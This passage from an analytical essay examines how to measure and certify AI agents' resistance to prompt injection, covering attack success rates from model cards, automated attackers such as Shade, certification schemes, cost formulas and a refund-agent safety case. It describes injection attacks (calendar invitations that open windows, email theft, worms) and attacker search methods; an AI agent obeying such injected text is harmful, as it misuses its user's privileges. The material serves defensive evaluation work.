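Fable 5.1 resisted attacks much better when operating a computer screen, where Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts without probes. In a third test, Anthropic took attacks developed against an older model and tried them ten times each in 110 web-browsing environments. They succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts without extra safeguards, and in none with the probes and a program that blocks dangerous tool calls.

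Attacks that never succeed in a test may still succeed in use. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For 1,100 attempts, that is 0.27%, or 27 victims among 10,000 users. But attempts in the same environment tend to have the same result, so it is more cautious to count the 110 environments instead. The attacks might then work in as many as 2.7% of similar environments.

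### Why figures from different cards don't compare

Anthropic changed the tests between July and September, so Opus 5's higher attack success rates in September may not mean that the model became less secure. Its 15-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, but the benchmark also grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts, up from 0.56%.

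In September, Anthropic ran the Shade tests for the first time with its classifiers for dangerous computer security and biology requests left on. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less robust model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the answers in the Opus 5 coding test, which probably accounts for most of the increase in the Shade result. Attacks succeeded in seven scenarios in both months against Sonnet 5, whose answers never came from another model.

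The effect was larger for Fable 5.1, where Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the answers in the test with the earlier attacker. Shade never succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this doesn't establish how the model would have handled the others. The results show that a safeguard against one kind of misuse can make an agent more vulnerable to another, so an evaluator has to test the complete product, including any model that takes over.

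Anthropic's benchmark results exclude protections designed specifically against injection, whereas the other companies' models ran on public services that may have included them. Models also tend to do worse on the benchmark when people who attacked them earlier helped write it, so in September Anthropic left out some older models that recent contests had targeted.

Attack success rates depend on what is counted. When the earlier Shade attacked Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of 40 scenarios (68%). In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts per environment and counted successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered. The resulting rate, 1.4% with improved safeguards, can't be compared directly with the later results from ten attempts per environment.

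The setting affects the success rate at least as much as the model does. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A success rate for injection is close to useless unless it is reported with the setting, attacker, number of attempts, safeguards and unit of counting.

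### How certification treats chance

Smartcard evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a product, so they sometimes have to estimate how long an attack would take to complete. Under Joint Interpretation Library rules, they can award the extra points for an attack of over four months only if analysis or measurements justify extrapolating the time, and "intuition and success by chance are not sufficient criteria".

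Evaluators can still use probabilities. One lucky success is too little evidence for most estimates, but an evaluator can use a success rate measured over thousands of attempts to calculate how long an attacker would need on average. The Common Criteria annex converted guesses at a terminal into hours this way.

For attacks on agents, the rating depends on whether the attacker wants to reach one particular agent or any of many. At the 0.07% success rate from the Gray Swan benchmark, and assuming independent attempts, an attacker who can send ten emails a day to one executive's agent needs about 1,425 attempts. That takes 142 days, which is worth 15 Common Criteria points for elapsed time. An attacker who sends the same text to 10,000 agents can expect seven successes on the first day, for 0 points. The 15 points overstate the first attacker's effort, because a script can send the emails unattended.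 However, the executive's staff would probably notice them long before day 142.

The smartcard guidance addresses a similar problem by calling an attack "not practical" if it takes too long to be useful. Extracting a stolen card's individual keys in a week is useless if an online service cancels them within days, but an attack that takes a year may still be useful if the card contains keys for the whole system. The guidance therefore recommends deciding whether an attack is practical separately for each attack scenario, which seems right for agents as well.

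Biometric systems are a closer precedent, because a sensor may accept a fake fingerprint on one try and reject it on the next. Testers who follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing how well systems detect such fakes, group them by material and method, for example gelatine fingerprints or printed photographs of faces. They present each kind many times and report the share that the system accepts. The result for a given attack potential is the highest acceptance rate among the kinds of fake that need no more than that potential, because an attacker would use whichever works best. ISO/IEC 19989, which adapts Common Criteria evaluation to biometric products, covers this kind of testing.

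An evaluator could rate an agent the same way, with a success rate for each level of effort. For Fable 5.1, attacks copied from a contest would give a rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts, and a specially trained attacker would give 56.87% per attempt in the coding scenarios. The two rates come from different scenarios, and one covers up to 15 attempts while the other covers a single attempt, so a proper rating would need both attackers to run on the same tasks with the same number of attempts.

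The fingerprint precedent has limits because a reader can lock after a few failures, while an agent may keep reading new messages all day. Testers can also make a reasonable list of materials for fake fingers, but an attacker can write an injection in countless ways, and nobody knows whether the evaluator's list includes the worst kind.

### Measuring cost directly

Another option is to drop the points and measure what a successful attack costs, in queries to the agent, tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for), money or hours of work. If attempts are independent and each costs c, the average cost of a success is c/p. The attacker also has to develop the text. If development costs D and the attack reaches n victims, the average cost per victim is

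D/n + c/p

Suppose development costs $5,000, each message costs one cent, and 1% of messages succeed. A hundred messages cost $1 and produce one victim on average, for a total of $5,001. Ten thousand messages produce about 100 victims, at a total cost of $51 per victim. The formula keeps the two smartcard phases separate, with development in D and repetition in c, and also includes the success rate.

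Dividing 1 by the published success rate gives the average number of attempts per success. This is about 1,425 for the contest attacks on Fable 5.1 and about 32 for those on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Shade against Opus 5, it is 1.1, or 5.5 with probes. These figures leave out the cost of training Shade, which Anthropic doesn't report and which may be most of the expense.

Counting queries gives a measure of attack effort that doesn't depend on prices, but it leaves out work done without querying the target. A cost in money includes all the effort, but it falls whenever a provider cuts its prices, even if the attack hasn't changed. Hours of skilled work are closest to what the points tables were meant to measure, but automating the attack tends to eliminate them.

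### The comparison with cryptography

Hofer, Fischer and Baader argue in *How We Evaluate Model Risk* for measuring attackers' computing effort. They work at Snyk, which sells security products, so this is a vendor's account of its own method. They reason that a flaw in ordinary code either exists or doesn't, but a language model responds probabilistically to an unlimited range of inputs, so nobody can prove that it will never make a dangerous tool call. Evaluators can only measure how much effort it takes to cause such a call, much as cryptographers consider a cipher more secure when the best known attack on it takes more computation.

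In Snyk's test, an agent does an ordinary task until it reaches a place where an attacker could have put text. The program then runs a black-box search for an injection that works, rewinding the agent to that point for each attempt. The search ends when a model that scores the agent's responses judges that an injection has succeeded, or when the attacker's budget runs out. The agent then continues with the best injection found, and the program checks whether the harmful result actually occurred. A real attacker can't rewind a victim's agent, but can get a similar effect by practising on a copy.

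Snyk's published scores don't quite match the argument. Snyk fixes the attacker's budget, measures how often attacks succeed, and combines the results into a risk score from 0 to 1,000. It doesn't report how much computation each success took. A cryptographer would want the success rate at many different budgets, or the budget needed to reach an agreed success rate.

Snyk's ranking also differs from the one on Gray Swan's benchmark. On 16 August 2026, Snyk scored GPT-5.6 Terra at 83 and GPT-5.5 at 92, where lower is safer, but Anthropic's July figures for Gray Swan's benchmark showed GPT-5.5 to be much safer than Terra. The two results don't contradict each other, because Snyk's score includes other risks, such as biased answers and insecure code, but this also means that a single score is a poor guide to injection risk. Hofer and colleagues at Snyk acknowledge that a better attacker or a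 larger budget could raise their numbers.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison more formally. Cryptographers once trusted a cipher until somebody broke it, but they now define security as a game in which an adversary with stated powers tries to produce a forbidden result. The adversary's advantage is roughly how much better it does than chance, and a system is secure if every adversary with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage. Cryptographers can often prove that a system is secure by showing that anyone who won the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently.

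Villa and colleagues define two such games for AI systems. Completeness means that the system behaves as it should when nobody attacks it. Security means that an adversary with given powers can't make it misbehave. Those powers might include seeing the model's weights, tampering with its training data or, as in indirect injection, inserting text into what it reads. These definitions are useful because evaluators have to write down what the attacker can do, and because a system that refuses every request fails completeness.

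The games don't yet give an agent a security level. They need a rule that decides whether a result is helpful and harmless, and Villa and colleagues accept that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. An agent also has no equivalent of a cipher's key length. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key, so designers can make the adversary's chance of success as small as they like. Developers have no comparable setting for repeatedly halving that chance on an agent, and even Fable 5.1's 0.07% is very high by the standards of ciphers.

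### The best known attack

The effort measured in a test is only an upper limit on the effort the easiest attack requires. If the best attack an evaluator knows takes 37 attempts, the easiest takes 37 or fewer, and more testing can only lower the number. In tests of Opus 5 with the same 40 scenarios and the same safeguards, the earlier Shade needed about 37 attempts per success and the stronger one needed 1.1, although the model was no weaker in the second test.

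Cryptography has this problem too, since nobody has proved that the common ciphers can't be broken with little effort. But specialists have spent decades trying to break them, and the estimated effort needed to break the best ones has changed little, which makes the estimate useful. For prompt injections, the estimate can fall by a factor of more than 30 because one company trained its attacker for longer.

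Points tables have the same limit, but it is harder to see in them. A drop from 37 attempts to 1.1 is obvious in a cost figure, but a program can make either number of attempts in less than a day, so both score 0 for elapsed time.

The limit also applies only to attackers with the same access as the tester. Shade had trained on the scenarios in which Anthropic tested it, and an outsider without them might need many more than 37 attempts. The measured effort can therefore be too low for that outsider, as well as too high for an attacker with a better program. More testing can reduce the overestimate, but reducing the underestimate requires a test in which the attacker doesn't know the deployment in advance and the effort of learning about it is counted.

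## What a rating can support in a safety case

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent read customers' emails and pay refunds. To argue that outsiders won't trick the agent into paying money it shouldn't, the shop's safety case could go through four steps:

1. The agent pays a false refund only if somebody's injection succeeds.
2. A successful injection takes at least Moderate attack potential.
3. The attackers the shop expects have less than that.
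4. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

### Where the argument can fail

The first step assumes that injection is the only route to the harm. But the agent might misread the refund policy without any attacker, or believe a customer who lies about a broken kettle. A rating of injections doesn't cover that lie, because the customer supplies false facts rather than instructions. The safety case needs separate arguments for these routes.

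The second step assumes that the evaluators found the easiest attack on the agent the shop runs. A Common Criteria result doesn't guarantee this. Under the EU regulation on such certificates, published by EUR-Lex (2025), an AVA_VAN level indicates roughly how hard evaluators looked for weaknesses before concluding that a product resists attack. That is decent evidence for products that laboratories have attacked for many years, but weaker evidence for agents, since training one attacking program for longer cut its attempts per success from about 37 to 1.1.

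For the third step, the shop has to know something about its attackers. *Methodology for Sectoral Cybersecurity Assessments* (Andrukiewicz, Atallah and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method, developed for ENISA, in which an industry collects threat intelligence on who might attack it, why and with what abilities, and then sets security levels to match. The method suits industries that can pool what they know. The shop could learn from it that refund fraudsters are numerous and mostly unskilled.

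That finding could go out of date as soon as somebody releases a good injection program. The release would also lower the attack potential needed for the injection, so the second and third steps would fail together, and neither can serve as a backup for the other in the safety case.

The last step goes from effort to risk, which Common Criteria doesn't attempt. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, compares the "residual" weaknesses allowed in a certified product to an accepted residual risk. But it notes that the standard leaves out impact and always assumes the worst case. The shop still has to show how much money it could lose, and how often.

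### When every path is easy

An undefended agent usually fails at the second step, because the injection requires only Basic attack potential, which means high feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434. If every path is highly feasible, risk depends on impact alone and the feasibility rating adds no information. This nearly happened with Gemini, where 13 of the 14 threats had the same likelihood.

The shop can't use such a rating to rank the threats, but the rating is a reason to stop relying on the model's resistance to injection. The shop can instead assume that an injection will succeed and argue that the result would be tolerable.

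The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends something close to this. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, its technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which the attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

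David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can always manipulate into misusing its privileges. Detectors and special training can make attacks less likely to work, but the remaining risk has to be managed through design and operation. He says a system that can't tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model.

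This argument is based on how the models work, and he states it with some caution. Resistance still matters, since an attack that works once in 1,400 attempts is less of a problem than one that works every third time. But the argument gives limits on what the agent can do priority over attempts to keep bad text out. It also means that impact should be rated by the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

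The table applies this rule to the shop, with risk values from the illustrative matrix used earlier.

| Design | Feasibility | Impact | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays any refund | high | severe | 5 |
| Payment system caps refunds at €50 each and €500 a day | high | moderate | 3 |
| Staff approve every refund | depends on how often they approve false ones | severe | 2 to 5 |
| Agent drafts replies and can't pay | path removed | – | – |

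The daily cap matters more than the cap on each refund. An attacker can copy an injection into a thousand emails, and a thousand refunds of €50 come to €50,000.

Approval is harder to rate because an employee who sees 200 genuine refunds a day may approve a false one without checking it, and the shop can find out whether this happens only by slipping test cases into the queue. Nassi and colleagues left one such measure, a countdown with a cancel button, out of their rating because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack, but they counted requests for confirmation, which give the user much the same responsibility.

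An undo button can also lower the impact of some harms, such as a deleted appointment, but not others, such as a stolen email. On the scale that Nassi and colleagues use, the operational impact of an action is minor if the user can easily reverse it and severe if reversing it takes significant effort.

Limiting an agent's permissions also limits what it can do. Nassi and colleagues advise users to switch off agents they don't need, but they leave this out of their rating too, because they want defences that keep a function safe instead of disabling it. The NCSC accepts that some functions may have to be removed.

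### Blocking a path instead of making it harder

An evaluator can tell a block from an obstacle by supposing that the model does exactly what the attacker wants. If the harm still can't happen, the design blocks the path. Otherwise, the design only makes the path harder, even if attacks rarely succeed in tests. A detector is an obstacle because different wording may get past it, and a request for approval is an obstacle because the user may agree. A payment system that sends money only to the card that paid for the order is a block.

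A blocked path shouldn't get points. The nearest equivalent in Common Criteria is a window of opportunity of "none", but it is imperfect because the attacker can still reach the agent and only the final harmful action is unavailable. ISO/SAE 21434 has no rating below "very low", so a blocked path with severe impact would still get a risk value of 2 in the illustrative matrix. It makes more sense to remove the path from the list and record the rule that blocks it.

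The evaluator then rates the remaining paths. With the card rule in place, an injection can't send the shop's money to a stranger, but a customer can still use one to get a refund for a kettle without returning it. That path is as easy as before, but the shop loses less per attack. Other paths bypass the rule, for instance through a programming error in the payment system or an employee who switches the rule off. The existing points tables handle these ordinary software and staff problems fairly well.

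A block also needs a different kind of evidence. A thousand failed injections are weak evidence that the card rule works, since the model may not have followed any of them. The evaluator needs to read the code, look for every route by which the agent can cause a payment, and try forbidden payments directly, without the model.

David C passes on a more general rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends a calendar invitation has no right to open the user's windows, so an assistant that has read the invitation shouldn't be able to open them either. The restriction would have to last as long as the text stays in the conversation, because the calendar attack took effect only after the user said thank you. This would annoy a user who asks about the week's events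 and then wants the lights turned on, but starting a new conversation would restore the privileges.

### The defended Gemini assistant again

Nassi and colleagues gave attacks on their proposed assistant a likelihood score of 7 out of 18, where a higher score means an easier attack. The table scores the same assistant twice, with an optimistic reading that assumes untested defences work and a cautious reading that assumes the results of attacks on other defences carry over to them.

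| Factor | Original | Optimistic | Cautious | What the two readings assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 3 | a single GPU, or a laptop and a rented model |
| Expertise | 1 | 1 | 2 | an AI expert, or a computing graduate with a ready-made program |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | 3 | anyone can send an invitation at any time |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 2 | details of the defences, or only the victim's email address |
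| Elapsed time | 0 | 0 | 2 | several months, or under a week |
| User interaction | 2 | 1 | 2 | the user must approve an unusual request, or approves out of habit |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 14 | |

The optimistic total is the same as the original because two changes cancel out. Removing the GPU cluster, which the experiments don't support, makes the attack easier by one point, and the requests for confirmation make it harder by one point. Attacks are rated "unlikely" under the optimistic total and "likely" under the cautious one.

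| Impact | No defences | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | critical | medium | very high |
| Severe | very high | medium | high |
| Moderate | high | low | high |
| Minor | medium | very low | medium |
| Negligible | low | very low | low |

On the cautious reading, the five defences lower the risk of only five threats, each by one class: opening the windows, streaming video, stealing emails, the worm and stealing meeting details. Phishing, which already had a lower likelihood, stays at very high risk. Ten of the 14 threats remain at high risk or above, the same number as without defences.

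The next table starts from the optimistic reading and changes one assumption at a time. It also gives Common Criteria points, where a higher total means a harder attack.

| Change | Likelihood score | Risk at critical impact | Common Criteria points | Claims that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | medium | 27 | none |
| A ready-made program replaces the expert | 8 | high | 24 | AVA_VAN.5 |
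| A week is enough | 9 | high | 18 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| Attackers need no inside knowledge | 9 | high | 16 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| A week is enough, without inside knowledge | 11 | very high | 7 | all |
| All changes (cautious reading) | 14 | very high | 4 | all |

Each single change in the table alters the outcome on both scales. Time and inside knowledge matter most, because changing both takes the assistant from passing every Common Criteria claim to failing every one. These two factors also have the least evidence, since nobody has built this assistant and attacked it. A developer who wants a firmer rating should test them first by giving a red team a week and no documents.

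Choosing one reading for the whole assistant would be a mistake because the defences differ between threats. Nassi and colleagues gave all five classes of threat the same score, but they rely on all five defences for only two classes, those in which the injection starts another agent or opens an app. For attacks that misuse the calendar tool itself, they rely on one defence, the limit on how many tools or agents a request can trigger.

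That one defence may not apply to the paper's own example, the attack that deletes an appointment. Within a single agent, the limit requires the user's approval only from the second tool onwards. The injected instruction takes effect at the user's next message, when the assistant needs only one tool. If the rule about confirming actions that involve outside content doesn't also cover the calendar, the attack is as easy as it was without defences, and its likelihood score should be 15. That makes the risk medium instead of very low.

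The case for the defences is stronger for the attack that opens windows. The proposal includes a policy that stops the assistant from starting another agent after it has read outside content. If ordinary code enforces that policy, it blocks the attack path unless the user confirms the action. Neither a rating of 7 nor one of 14 describes this well. The risk then depends on how often users approve a request to open a window when they hadn't asked to open it, which is much easier to measure than the months of work a hypothetical expert might need.

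### Keeping a rating current

EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, has separate procedures for changed products and changed attacks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) clarifies both. When a product changes, the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. A change that could adversely affect the assurance in the certificate is major and requires a new evaluation, while a minor change needs only a maintenance report. Several minor changes can add up to a major one, and even a bug fix can count as major because its effects are hard to predict.

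If the product stays the same but the threats change, the scheme may require a re-assessment. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. According to the annex that Lexaris reproduces, the holder may also start a review when the certificate has less than nine months to run, when something relevant has changed, or to have the vulnerability assessment repeated against current attacks. Japan's scheme separates maintenance from re-assessment in the same way, as IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* explains.

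The two procedures suit agents well, but they would have to be used more often than usual. Certificates typically last five years, according to Malacario and colleagues, and apply to one version in one configuration. A new model can be better or worse at resisting injections, so replacing the model would be a major change by the Commission's definition, and some developers replace theirs every few months. New attacks would also call for frequent re-assessments of agents that hadn't changed.

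Malacario and colleagues want to speed up this work by calculating attack potential from the CVSS scores of published vulnerabilities. They took 20 vulnerabilities that their agency's laboratory had found and one evaluator had scored on both scales. In the more promising of their two attempts, they drew a straight line from the lowest possible exploitability to the highest:

attack potential = 24.77 − 6.37 × exploitability

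The line put 12 of the 20 attacks in the right band, but rated four too hard and four too easy. Rating an attack too hard is the dangerous error, because evaluators may then dismiss a real weakness as residual. In one place the paper calls these overestimates the milder error, which looks like a slip. The paper concludes that more data and a better curve are needed.

The formula also inherits the weaknesses of CVSS. The calendar attack has an exploitability of 2.84, which gives 6.7 points, close to the 6 from scoring it by hand. If the analyst judged the attack complex instead of simple, exploitability would fall to 1.62 and the score would rise to 14.5 points, moving the attack from Basic to Moderate.

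Malacario and colleagues' calculation also doesn't account for how easily an attack can be copied. They recognise that published attack code affects the time, expertise, knowledge and equipment an attacker needs. But they use the CVSS exploitability formula, which doesn't include CVSS's measure of exploit code maturity. An injection that an expert has just found would therefore get the same rating as one that anyone can paste.

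ISO and SAE, which publish ISO/SAE 21434, are working on a different problem, which is how a customer can tell a supplier what strength of protection it expects. Their answer is targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the feasibility rating that a component should have once its defences are in place. In an example from *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025), a carmaker orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and asks for TAF 1 on the component's communication path. This means that the defences must reduce the feasibility of a given attack path to medium. The carmaker doesn't have to reveal the design of the rest of the system.

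TAF is part of ISO/SAE 8475, which isn't finished. In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2025) expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, but the latest version in the German standards catalogue, DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), is a draft from July. Lightman, who co-chairs the project, describes the TAF annex as informative, so it won't be binding.

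A shop could set its AI supplier a similar target, such as medium feasibility for false refunds through customer emails. But the supplier can't meet that target alone, because the feasibility also depends on the tools and mail filters the shop adds. The target would have to specify which parts of the attack path the supplier protects and which the shop protects. Because the target is only a requirement, the safety case would still need test results showing that the agent meets it.

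The same draft's cybersecurity assurance levels suit agents better. They set how thoroughly engineers must work on a security goal, and Wooderson explains that the level depends on the impact and the attack vector. Lightman's reason is that the level should rest on stable factors, while risk can change over time. The feasibility of attacking an agent can change overnight, but the damage a false payment could do stays much the same until somebody changes the agent's permissions. The amount of testing should therefore depend on the impact, even when the current feasibility rating is low.

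No official points table for prompt injection seems to be in preparation. The project on attack potential for deep learning, described in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, is about image recognition, such as face recognition and autonomous driving, although other fields may use it. ISO lists the project as still under development.

### What a usable rating has to state

EUCC certification reports are a good model for what to write down. The European Commission requires them to give the version of every evaluated component, the settings used in testing, the assumptions about how customers will use the product, and any relevant threats that the product doesn't counter. A report on an agent needs all of this, plus a description of the attacker. The table shows what the shop's entry for one path might look like, with invented results.

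| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and path | false refund, through instructions in a customer's email |
| Model | exact version, and any model that takes over when the first one declines |
| Tools and permissions | reads orders; pays refunds to the original card, up to €500 a day |
| Defences | version and settings of the detector; payment rules |
| Paths ruled out | payment to any other card, as long as the card rule is on |
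| Attacker | one expert for a week, no inside documents, a named attack program |
| Budget | 2,000 attempts and $1,000 |
| Result | 3 successes; 7 points, Basic |
| Scale | Common Criteria points, 2022 edition |
| Test date | 7 September 2026; repeat within three months |

The result should be reported with the attacker's budget because neither means much alone. Three successes in 2,000 attempts is a poor result for a defence if the attacker gets 2,000 attempts, but a fairly good one if the shop blocks senders after five attempts. The edition of the scale also matters because the points can change. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) is now in version 2, from December 2025, and certifications in progress when such a document changes may continue under the old version.

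The entry should also name the events that end its validity before the three months are up:

- The supplier changes the model, the fallback model or the standing instructions.
- The shop adds a tool, a permission or a new source of text.
- Somebody publishes an injection or attack program that works on a similar agent.
- The shop's logs show signs of an attack.

A small change to the product can raise an attack's risk rating even if the model, the defences and the attack stay the same. Nassi and colleagues expect attacks on assistants that process incoming messages without waiting for a question. Adding that feature to the defended Gemini assistant would raise the score for user interaction from 2 to 3 and the original total from 7 to 8. Stealing a user's emails would then go from medium to high risk.

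Logs help with the last item because, as David C points out, attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and failed tool calls may show them doing so if they practise on the shop's own agent. An attacker who practises on a copy leaves no trace in the shop's logs until the finished injection arrives, so a log with no failed tool calls isn't a reason to extend the rating beyond its date.
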